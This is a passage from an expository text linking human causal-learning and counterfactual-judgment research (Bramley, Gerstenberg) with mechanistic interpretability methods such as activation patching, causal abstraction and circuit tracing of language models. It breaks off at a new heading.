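The parameter ω sets how strongly a learner favours the more probable edits to their causal graph. At ω = 0 they edit at random, at ω = 1 they choose each option in proportion to its probability, and at very high values they nearly always take the best one. When Bramley and colleagues fitted the model, the typical person reconsidered between one and two links after each result and had an ω between 4 and 9, which means they strongly favoured the best local change. This improves a hypothesis quickly, but a person can get stuck on a wrong graph that is better than every graph one edit away.

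Learners in this account also choose their tests locally. They pick something they are unsure about, such as one link, the effects of one variable, or whether their current graph is better than one with no links, and then choose a test that would be informative about it. A test can therefore be a good way to answer the learner's question even though an ideal experimenter would never run it.

Bramley and colleagues compared the model with data from the 2015 experiment and two new experiments. Participants saw a few circles on a screen and could fix any of them on or off. They then pressed a button to see which of the others lit up, and after every test they updated the arrows they had drawn to show the causal links. In the first new experiment, the old drawing disappeared each time, so participants couldn't appear consistent just by leaving it unchanged. In the second, participants were not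 told how reliable the links were, and only some participants could still see their old drawing.

| Data | People | Variables | Links people changed per test | Links changed by a simulated learner using all the evidence | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 experiment | 139 | 3 | 0.66 | 1.02 | Local edits |
| First new experiment | 120 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.47 | Local edits |
| | | 4 | 1.69 | 2.94 | |
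| Second new experiment | 111 | 3 | 0.73 (drawing stayed), 1.02 (drawing disappeared) | 1.86 | Simple endorsement |

People's judgements were "sticky". They changed fewer links after each test than a learner who weighed all the evidence afresh would have. When they did change links, they tended to fit the latest result and ignore earlier ones. Some of the stickiness came from the display, since people changed less when they could still see their old drawing, but much of it remained when they couldn't. The more successful participants made smaller changes than the others, partly because people who clicked at random made large ones.

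Across the experiments, people got roughly 60% of the links right, compared with the third they would get by guessing. They did worst on chains, where they often added a direct link from the first variable to the last because they had failed to keep the middle one switched off. The model's explanation is that someone who considers the link between A and C before drawing A → B and B → C has no reason to think that B might interfere.

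In two rival accounts, people also work with one graph at a time. In simple endorsement, they draw an arrow from whatever they switched on to everything that then lit up, and remove arrows to anything that stayed off. In "win-stay, lose-sample", they keep a graph until a result surprises them, then pick a new one in light of all the evidence so far. All three accounts fit much better than an exact calculation over all graphs. The local-edit model had the best total score, but win-stay, lose-sample best described more individuals (102, compared with 85 for local edits and 80 for simple endorsement). These counts are uncertain because the fitting procedure often misclassified simulated local editors as people making random edits. The evidence that people work from a single graph is therefore stronger than the evidence that they revise it through local edits.

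People's explanations of their tests also fit a local strategy. On a final problem, the 111 participants in the second new experiment explained each test before seeing its result. On the first test they most often wanted to know what a particular component did, and on later tests they most often wanted to know about a specific link. Only five people gave the same kind of reason all six times. Across all three sets of data, one of the local accounts best described the test choices of 277 of the 370 participants, while the ideal-experimenter account best described those of 58.

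### Tests that cannot tell two hypotheses apart

People also like tests that should produce the result their hypothesis predicts. Suppose someone is deciding between a chain, A → B → C, and a common cause, B ← A → C. Switching on B distinguishes the two, since C follows only in the chain. Switching on A feels natural because B and C should both turn on, but that should happen under both structures.

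In *Modeling active learning decisions during causal learning* (2013), Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis asked people to decide between pairs of hypotheses like these. People often chose useful tests, but they also often chose confirmatory tests, whose expected result was typical of one structure and did not always separate it from the other. The follow-up, *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2014), found that most people mixed the two strategies and shifted between them depending on how well each was likely to work. A fuller version published in 2015 added an experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on confirmatory tests.

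The habit weakens with age but doesn't disappear. Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues gave 40 puzzles to each of 90 people between 7 and 25, and found that the use of tests that distinguish between hypotheses increased through adolescence and then levelled off. In the first of the two new experiments by Bramley and colleagues, adults switched on a component 49% of the time if they thought it had effects, and 30% if they thought it had none.

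Confirmatory testing can provide strong evidence if most possible links don't exist and the test produces exactly what someone predicted. *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* (Bramley, Jones and colleagues, 2022) points out that the textbook rule of changing one thing at a time has exceptions, because its efficiency depends on how many variables are likely to matter. If exactly one of eight settings causes a fault, changing half of the remaining suspects each time finds it in three tests, while changing one at a time can take seven.

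An experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result. A user who thinks the bank favours premium cardholders might test only cardholders with high incomes. Every approval would then seem to support the belief, though income could also explain it.

### Letting users experiment on an AI system

If people learn by making small repairs to one hypothesis, an explanation of an AI system may work better as something to experiment with than as a finished account. A complete description would require users to replace their whole picture at once, which people rarely do. A tool could instead find out what a user currently believes and suggest a test for which that belief and a slightly better one predict different results. The user who thinks the premium card secures approval would first try giving it to a low earner. After the refusal, they might raise the income while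 keeping the card and debt fixed.

Such a tool could also help with steps people tend to miss, by automatically holding the other inputs constant and repeating each test when the system's answers vary. In both of the new experiments by Bramley and colleagues, accuracy fell when components came on by themselves more often, but less reliable links made no clear difference. By analogy, a chatbot may be especially confusing if its answers change for reasons unrelated to the user's edit, and users would not see this problem if the tool showed only one answer before the edit and one after.

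Small steps can't help a user whose belief is wrong but better than every similar belief. In that case the explanation has to show the user the very different alternative directly. The evidence for small steps is also indirect, because these experiments used circles, gears and rockets, and none of them tested explanations of an AI system.

Studies of interactive tools give the general idea some support. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave 199 people different interfaces for understanding an algorithm that made university admissions decisions. Interactive explanations improved people's understanding more than explanations that showed the algorithm's inner workings, although they took longer to use. Neither the interface nor how well people understood the algorithm affected how much they trusted its decisions.

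Better comprehension does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran large randomised experiments on three tasks in which people made predictions with help from an AI. Interactive explanations made the help seem more useful, but they did little to improve people's performance and may have reinforced their biases. Confirmatory testing would produce this result, because users who try only the changes they expect to work will be more satisfied but no better informed, though the experiments did not establish that this was the reason.

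Both studies are several years old, and neither compared free exploration with tests chosen to challenge each user's beliefs. A fair trial of the small-steps idea would make that comparison and then have both groups predict the system's behaviour on new inputs.

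## Experiments on the inside of a neural network

A user who edits a loan application and resubmits it learns how the output depends on the input, but not how the system gets from one to the other. Researchers who have their own copy of a neural network can experiment on the steps in between. They can overwrite any internal value, let the network compute the rest, and rerun the test thousands of times under identical conditions. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses such methods to work out what a network computes internally.

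Its researchers also learn by watching, often with a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal values. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a probe cannot show that a language model plans its words in advance. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't plan, yet a probe could probably predict its future outputs. Researchers have to change a value to find out what it does, because information can be present in a network without affecting the output, much as the premium card accompanied loan approvals without causing them.

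### Activation patching

The most common way to do this is activation patching, which means replacing an internal value with its value from another run. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes the word more probable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask which parts of a model lead it to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". With invented scores, the procedure goes like this:

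1. *Choose two inputs that differ in one respect.* The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in".
2. *Run the clean prompt and save the internal values.* The output score is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Here it is 3.
3. *Run the corrupted prompt.* The model now favours "Paris", and the score is −1.
4. *Run the corrupted prompt again with one value replaced.* The researcher overwrites the output of one part with the value saved from the clean run, and the network recomputes everything downstream. The score rises to 2.
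5. *Compute the share of the difference restored.*
6. *Repeat for other parts of the network.*

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The fourth step is an intervention, do(X = x), with x taken from another run. The pair of prompts determines what it can reveal. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch tests only for information that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. To find where the model represents the language, a researcher would pair the clean prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro". Zero ablation, which sets a value to zero instead, is less specific because it removes every kind of information at once.

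The shares for different parts can add up to far more than 1, because when information passes through several parts in a row, patching any one of them can restore most of the difference. A share of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the part alone accounts for three quarters of the difference. A patch can also raise the score just by doing damage. In this example, a patch that wiped out the model's preference between the two cities would move the score from −1 to 0 and "restore" 0.25 without carrying any information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking several measures. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way of corrupting the input can both change the conclusions.

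The direction of copying matters too. Suppose that two parts, A and B, produce the output between them, and the researcher patches only A:

| What the output needs | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Nothing changes | The behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes |

Researchers can test whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour by copying its clean values into the corrupted run, and whether it is necessary by copying its corrupted values into the clean run. A researcher who tries only one of these could miss a part that matters.

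A variant called path patching lets a change in one part of the network affect only one chosen later part. This separates direct influences from indirect ones, just as holding the middle variable of a chain fixed does. People in the learning experiments often forgot to hold that variable fixed.

### Matching a network to a simple causal model

Patching can establish that a part matters without revealing what it computes. For that, researchers need a hypothesis about the computation, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a way to test one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs have the same relation, that is, whether both match or both differ. A simple causal model of the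 solution is:

- first = 1 if objects 1 and 2 match, otherwise 0
- second = 1 if objects 3 and 4 match, otherwise 0
- answer = 1 if first = second, otherwise 0

Suppose a network solves the puzzle and a researcher thinks certain neurons hold the value of "first". The researcher runs the network on two circles followed by two stars. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. The researcher then replaces those neurons' values with the ones they had in another run, where the first pair was a circle and a square. In the causal model, the corresponding intervention sets "first" to 0 and leaves "second" at 1, so the answer becomes no. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should also become no, even though its input still shows two matching pairs.

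In general, the causal model is an abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention i in the chosen set:

τ(network after i) = causal model after ω(i)

Here ω maps each intervention on the network to the matching one on the causal model, and τ maps the network's values to values of the model's variables. Researchers usually measure how closely the network matches the causal model by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the two give the same answer.

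Intervening on a system's internal state can distinguish systems that no test of inputs and outputs could. Overwriting the score changes the decision in the bank program that computes a score, but the program with the enormous table has no score to overwrite.

A variable in the causal model can be spread across several neurons. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the two objects match, so both neurons are needed to represent "first". In a network that had learned the puzzle from examples, researchers could not match the causal model to any groups of neurons. They succeeded after applying a rotation, which describes the same internal values along new axes that each combine many neurons.

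### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older language models, does addition. They gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=", traced how it reached 95, and used interventions to check their explanation.

Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers from more interpretable units called features. Their largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical word. For the prompt being studied, they added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce and froze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features,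 words and error terms. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow with a number. The researchers removed the least influential parts of the graph and grouped similar features by hand.

The resulting graph has parallel paths that together give 95. Some estimate the size of the sum as near 92. Another uses only the last digits, where features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5".

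The graph describes the substitute model built from features, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues went back to Haiku and suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal values:

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 | The last-digit path weakens, the size paths stay mostly intact, and the output is 98 |
| Last digit of 59 | The output is 91 |
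| Approximate sizes of 36 and 59 | The size paths weaken and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| "6 plus 9" | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum is 95" | The answers spread over a wider range |

These results support the separation between the paths. The graph predicted which path would fail, but it did not reliably predict the resulting answer. Without the 6, Haiku gave a last digit of 8, which could be explained by its adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have made Haiku add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

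Much also remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much in an 18-layer research model. When they replaced its neuron layers with features and left out the error terms, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. On a representative prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input words through features, and 39% came from error terms. By a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit, 80% was explained. For another prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to a more readable 55 reduced that measure from 87% to 70%. The features reproduced Haiku's neuron layers less accurately than the small model's, with an error of about 22% compared with 11.5%, so more may well be unexplained in Haiku. Because the method freezes attention, the graphs don't show why a model moves information from one position to another.

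Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to Qwen-3, a family of open models, and added a control. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first output "an". The version with 14 billion parameters usually output "an" when it was correct, while the smallest versions always output "a". Features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly output "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features, as a control, did not.

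These features accounted for only a small share of the total influence on the output, and changing them had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". They explain why the model wrote "an" rather than "a", which is the kind of contrast people ask about, but they don't explain most of how the model produces an article at all.

### Grouping the parts

People in the learning experiments made mistakes with three or four variables. An attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, and often still has tens of thousands after the usual trimming. Someone therefore has to group the parts before anyone can reason about the graph, and a poor grouping will produce a poor explanation.

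Grouping variables that have opposite effects can leave a counterfactual question without a single answer. Suppose an analyst of the loan system merges income and debt into one variable, "total on the form", which is 32 for the applicant who earns 28 and owes 4. The analyst then asks what would happen if the total were 36. If the extra 4 is income, the score is 60 and the system approves the loan, but if it is debt, the score is 48 and the system refuses.

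Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects on later features have the same sign. In one prompt they merged three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered there. Other groupings are more debatable, such as their "Michael Jordan" group, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy". Intervening on a whole group doesn't settle such doubts, because a few members might produce the entire effect while the label describes the others.

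Automation makes the grouping faster. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the model found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. But features with similar descriptions can still have different effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, instead group features by how they respond to the input and influence the output, which is closer to what a causal variable requires. They found groups that researchers can adjust to control whether a particular prompt gets harmful advice out of a model.

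### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even careful experiments may leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85 perfect ones. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical role that fitted its activity, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 sets of roles fitted each circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 possible placements in total, and both algorithms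 passed every interchange intervention.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, but only up to four functions.

In the psychology experiments, participants who had to tell a chain from a common cause by watching could see the components and only had to find the links between them. An interpretability researcher also decides which neurons make up each component, which adds many more ways to find an explanation that fits. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so few tests could expose a wrong explanation.

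Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They doubt that simplicity could settle the choice between rival explanations, since one might have only one more part than another. But uniqueness matters to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour, because if three circuits can each produce it, deleting the one in the explanation leaves the other two.

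Another reply is that toy networks may be unrepresentative. The evidence from larger ones is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters are not unique either, but are functionally interchangeable. Each may capture part of the same mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied three families of language models and tested every subset of the neuron groups that an explanation would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

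*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all judged with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that behaves identically.

### When the translation does the work

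Causal abstraction depends on the translation τ between the network and the causal model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if τ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof makes fairly mild assumptions, including that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm and that no layer loses information about the input.

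The second assumption shows why the result is possible. If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the algorithm's variables from that layer, even if the network never computes them.

Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score can therefore reflect the translation more than the network.

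Researchers can allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the same experiments, the accuracy of these translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in this simple form, and some networks store at least some information in other ways. It may also allow some false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that translations slightly more flexible than rotations can link unrelated features. For instance, they can make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

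Geiger and colleagues respond that a match is a good explanation only if it helps predict cases that weren't used to find it. If a network really has a variable for "the second pair matches", the explanation should still work when arrows replace the faces or shapes in the puzzle. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this standard, because a translation they fitted on one set of names did badly on a different set. Predicting new cases is thus a test for explanations of a network's insides as well as for explanations written for users. The test may not single out one explanation, since two could predict equally well.

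### Backup components

A part of a neural network may matter even if removing it changes little, because other parts can compensate. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small, an early language model, handles sentences like the one about the mango found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads that normally contributed little took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers in a larger model.

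*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing a head's direct effect on the score of the correct word with the drop in that score when researchers remove the head. If the head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts must have made up the other 0.3. Someone who looked only at the final output would underestimate the head's direct effect by more than half. People have similar trouble with events that have two causes, each sufficient by itself.

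The compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important part still tends to have a visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% in the Hydra experiments. They also compare backups to parts connected by OR, where either part is enough on its own. Copying clean values into a corrupted run reveals each of these parts separately. Removing both at once also works, but the researcher has to suspect that there is a backup.

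*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether many of these parts are backups. In the example, the network might already contain a counterweight that subtracts 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. Removing the head would then also remove the counterweight's effect, and the score would again fall by 0.2, even though no other part had compensated for the loss. The two accounts differ about the intact network, where a counterweight already lowers the correct word's score and a backup does not. For the sentences about names, the paper found that all seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights.

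The method of removing a part also matters. Zero may be far outside the range of values that real inputs produce, so setting a part to zero may reveal little about how the network normally works. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

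## Judging the cause of an event by imagining it otherwise

Researchers who remove part of a neural network have to choose what to put in its place, and that choice can change their conclusions. People face a similar choice when they judge what caused an everyday event. To decide whether a driver's speed caused a crash, someone has to picture the same street and pedestrian with a slower car, then work out what would have happened. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and several colleagues describe this process with the counterfactual simulation model. They have tested it mostly on animations of billiard balls, where a computer can calculate what would have happened.

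### Taking a ball away and replaying the scene

In the simplest animation, ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, explains how the model decides whether A caused B to go through:

1. *Note what happened.* The balls collided, B went through the gate, and there were no other balls.
2. *Remove the candidate cause.* A disappears from the scene, and everything else stays as it was.
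3. *Simulate the rest.* A physics engine, like the ones in video games, works out where B goes without the collision. People can't be sure of B's path, so the model adds small random changes to B's motion from the moment the imagined scene departs from the real one.
4. *Repeat and count.* Each run gives a slightly different path. The causal rating is the share of runs in which the outcome changes.

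In Gerstenberg's example, B misses the gate in three of four runs, so the model is 75% certain that A caused it to go through. If S is everything that actually happened, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the simulated one, then:

rating = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove A) = 3/4

This is close to Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual, but it uses a physics engine instead of a short list of equations. The random changes represent the observer's uncertainty. The model assumes that people already know how balls move, so it describes how they judge a single event but not how they learned the physics.

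The second step is easy for a ball, which we can imagine absent. It is harder for a collision, because there are many ways for a collision not to happen, and harder still for an applicant's income, which always has some value. The applicant who earns 28 and owes 4 would still have been refused with an income of 30, but not with 32. The claim that the income caused the refusal is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative income. In law, the second step can mean imagining either that the defendant had not acted or that the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done in their place. These two versions could give different answers after a crash involving a self-driving car.

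### Evidence that people do this

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, showed 18 animations to two groups of 41 people. One group judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A. The other judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through, or prevented it. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96. When the first group was sure that ball B would have gone through anyway, the second group gave ball A little credit, even though it had hit ball B.

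Every animation in that study showed a different collision, so people might have been responding to something in the collisions themselves. The next experiment, with 82 people, ruled this out with pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate in both clips, but in one clip a brick would have stopped B anyway, and in the other the brick is out of the way. People said that A prevented B from going through only when the brick was out of the way. Another pair used a teleporter that would have carried B to the gate if it was switched on. The balls moved the same way whether it was on or off, but the causal ratings changed.

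The experiment also supports the idea that mental simulations are noisy. A version of the model that randomly changed B's direction by about 0.9 degrees at each time step correlated at 0.96 with people's counterfactual judgments, compared with 0.86 for a version that calculated B's path exactly.

Eye movements give more direct evidence. In Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, recorded where people looked while they watched similar clips, with ten people for each of three questions. The researchers counted how often people's eyes jumped to the path that B would have taken without A:

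| Question | Share of eye movements to B's imagined path |
|---|---|
| Would B have gone through the gate without A? | 22% |
| Did A cause B to go through, or prevent it? | 23% |
| Did B go through the middle of the gate, or miss it completely? | 6% |

The causal question did not mention any alternative to what happened, yet people who answered it looked at the path B would have taken as often as people who were asked to judge that path. They looked there more when it was hard to tell where B would have gone. The model also predicted the causal ratings better for people who looked there more, though that comparison included only ten people.

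### Why a forecast is not enough

The eye movements in the table all came before the balls collided, so strictly speaking, people were working out what would happen if A were absent, which is a hypothetical about the future. A counterfactual is about the past, and its answer can depend on things that nobody knew beforehand.

Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, separated hypothetical from counterfactual judgments by putting a block that sometimes moved in front of the gate. When the block covers the gate at first and slides away while the balls are rolling, someone making a hypothetical judgment early in the clip may expect it to stop B if A isn't there. By the end of the clip, someone making a counterfactual judgment knows that the gate was open by the time B would have arrived. People's causal ratings correlated at 0.99 with the counterfactual judgments and only 0.24 with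 the hypothetical ones.

Because of this difference, researchers also overestimated young children's counterfactual reasoning. Earlier studies seemed to show it in two-year-olds, but according to Gerstenberg's review, the children could often have got the right answer in other ways, such as by hypothetical reasoning. Children learn to reason counterfactually quite late. By six or seven, they can say that an outcome would still have happened if one of two sufficient causes had been missing.

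The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose an applicant with a debt of 4 gets a raise from 28 to 32 before applying, which lifts the score from 52 to 60. The raise would be decisive if the bar stayed at 60, but suppose the bank lowers it to 50 before deciding. The applicant would then have got the loan without the raise, so the raise did not cause the approval. An explanation of a past decision has to keep the circumstances of that decision fixed. For an AI service that changes often, these include the model version, because rerunning the current version shows only what that version would do.

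### Whether a cause mattered and how it mattered

Imagining the candidate cause removed does not explain every causal judgment. In a causal chain, one ball rolls into a stationary middle ball, which knocks a target ball through a gate. Without the middle ball, the first ball would have hit the target and knocked it through anyway. People still give the middle ball a fairly high share of the responsibility.

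In a double-prevention scene, the target ball rolls through the gate without touching anything. Another ball was about to knock it off course, but a third ball, the guard, knocked that one away. Without the guard, the target would have missed, yet people tend to give the guard a low rating as a cause.

Gerstenberg and colleagues explain both results by distinguishing two ways of making a difference. A whether-cause is something the outcome would not have happened without. A how-cause affects the details of the outcome. To test for a how-cause, the model shifts the candidate's starting position slightly and checks whether the target still goes through at exactly the same place and time. The middle ball is a how-cause, although the target would probably have gone in without it. The guard is a whether-cause but not a how-cause, since shifting it slightly doesn't change the target's path.

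The distinction also helps explain how people choose their words. In Gerstenberg's account, something "caused" an outcome if it was both a whether-cause and a how-cause, "enabled" it if it was a whether-cause, and "affected" it if it was either. By these definitions, the guard enabled the target to go through. This account, combined with a model of how speakers choose informative words, accurately predicted which description people picked.

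A further test asks whether a cause would have been sufficient. The model first removes the other candidate causes, and then checks whether this one makes a difference. Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted all three tests to the ratings that 41 people gave in 32 clips with two candidate causes:

rating = 11.0 + d × (29.0 × whether + 25.3 × how + 32.0 × sufficient)

Here d is the probability that removing the ball would have changed anything at all about the outcome, including its exact place and time. Putting the model's values for five of the clips into the formula gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

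| Scene | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | First ball | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 87 |
| | Middle ball | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Double prevention (d = 0.91) | Guard | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Two balls hit the target together, and both are necessary | Each ball | about 0.9 | 1 | about 0.1 | 66 |
| Two balls hit the target together, and either is enough | Each ball | 0.01 | 1 | about 1 | 68 |
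| One ball hits the target just before another would have | Ball that hits | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| | Late ball (d = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Philosophers call it overdetermination when either ball alone would be enough. A test based only on removal would give each ball full credit when both are necessary and none when either is enough. People give high ratings in both cases, as the formula predicts. Across all the clips, the formula's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a version that used only the whether test.

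People also differ in how much weight they give each test. Some rated the guard near zero, while others rated it highly. An explanation of an AI system can cause the same disagreement. Suppose a safety filter would have blocked a chatbot's answer, but an administrator had switched the filter off. The setting determined whether the user saw the answer but didn't affect its wording. Some users would say the setting caused the answer, and others would not. An explanation can avoid this disagreement by saying, "The filter would have blocked this answer, but it was off."

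### The case for forces

Some psychologists doubt that people need to imagine alternatives to judge causes. In the force dynamics model, which Phillip Wolff published in 2007, people judge causes from the forces in the event itself. Gerstenberg and colleagues illustrate the model with a toy boat and some fans. If the boat is not heading for a cone in the water and the fans push it into the cone, the fans cause it to hit the cone. If the boat is already heading for the cone and the fans blow from behind, they enable it to hit the cone. Wolff found in several experiments that the model accurately predicted which causal words people chose.

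This view has much in its favour. When one ball hits another, we seem to see the first make the second move, without feeling that we have imagined anything else. Forces also explain the ratings in the causal chain and in double prevention, because the middle ball passes force to the target and the guard does not. In these animations, a how-cause is a ball that passes force to the target, directly or through another ball. A defender of Wolff could fairly say that the simulation model succeeds with complicated scenes partly because it incorporates the rival theory.

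The pairs of identical collisions are the main evidence against a theory based only on forces, because people judged them differently even though the forces were the same. Wolff and colleagues later added "virtual forces", which would have acted if something had been different, to explain how an absence can be a cause. This brings counterfactuals back into the theory, but only for some cases. The results of older experiments conflict. Shultz concluded in 1982 that people care mainly about the mechanism that links cause and effect. But in a 2009 study by Chang, where a toy train knocked down a house of cards, people's judgments were the same whether someone had pushed the train or only opened a gate for it. Their judgments depended mostly on whether the cards would have fallen anyway.

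The best recent evidence for forces comes from Gerstenberg's own laboratory. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg made 20 videos with between 2 and 12 balls. One group of 50 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A (the "whether" question), another judged whether A influenced how B went through (the "how" question), and a third judged whether A caused it. The "how" answers alone predicted the causal judgments with a correlation of 0.935, and adding the "whether" answers raised it only to 0.941. Considered individually, 29 of the 50 people in the third group fitted a model with only "how", 12 fitted one with only "whether", and 9 fitted one with both.

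As the number of balls grew, people's "whether" answers moved further from the physics engine's calculations, while their "how" answers stayed accurate. In the most crowded scenes, people gave nearly the same answers to both questions, even when the correct answers differed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people stop simulating when a scene becomes too complicated and instead follow the chain of contacts from one ball to the next. This is a reasonable shortcut, because the two correct answers tend to be correlated in randomly generated scenes. There were only four videos for each number of balls, so it is unclear at how many balls people switch, or how sharply.

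This evidence suggests that people can simulate alternatives and often do, but mainly when there are few moving parts. AI systems have many. Someone who looks at a diagram of a network's internal connections, or at the words a program highlights as important, might therefore follow the visible path and assume that the output depended on it. People made the same mistake with twelve balls, although these experiments did not test whether they make it with networks.

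### When a backup was waiting

The simulation model still predicts ratings poorly in cases of preemption, where one ball knocks the target through the gate just before another ball would have done the same. These cases are in the last two rows of the ratings table. Almost everyone rates the ball that hits the target close to 100 and the late ball 0, but the formula gives 75 and 11.

The model's rating is too low because the target would have gone in anyway, so the ball that hit it is barely a whether-cause. People lower their ratings for that reason in other scenes, but not in this one. A theory based on forces can easily explain their ratings here, because only one ball touched the target.

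Gerstenberg and colleagues consider two ways to repair the model. The importance of each test might vary between situations, but then the model would need a further theory to predict how. Or people might drop the late ball from their mental picture because it did nothing, in which case removing the other ball would change the outcome. But the brick in the earlier clips did nothing either, and people clearly took it into account. Perhaps people ignore an idle object that would have produced the same outcome but keep one that would have prevented it. In the 2024 review, Gerstenberg still lists cases with more than one sufficient cause as a problem for future work.

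Whichever theory is right, people's judgments in these cases can be a poor guide to action. Suppose the bank adds a rule that refuses anyone with a recent missed payment, and the program checks this before it computes a score. The program then refuses an applicant with a missed payment, an income of 28 and a debt of 4 without computing a score. Most people would probably say that the missed payment caused the refusal, just as they credit the ball that got there first. That correctly describes what the program did, but if the applicant waits until the missed payment no longer counts and reapplies, the program will compute a score of 52 and refuse again.

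The attention heads with backups in GPT-2 small raise the same difficulty, because it is natural to credit only the head that copied the name. An explanation of a system with backups should therefore include both which component produced the output and what would have happened without that component, even though listeners may be satisfied with the first part alone.

### What the listener has to be able to run

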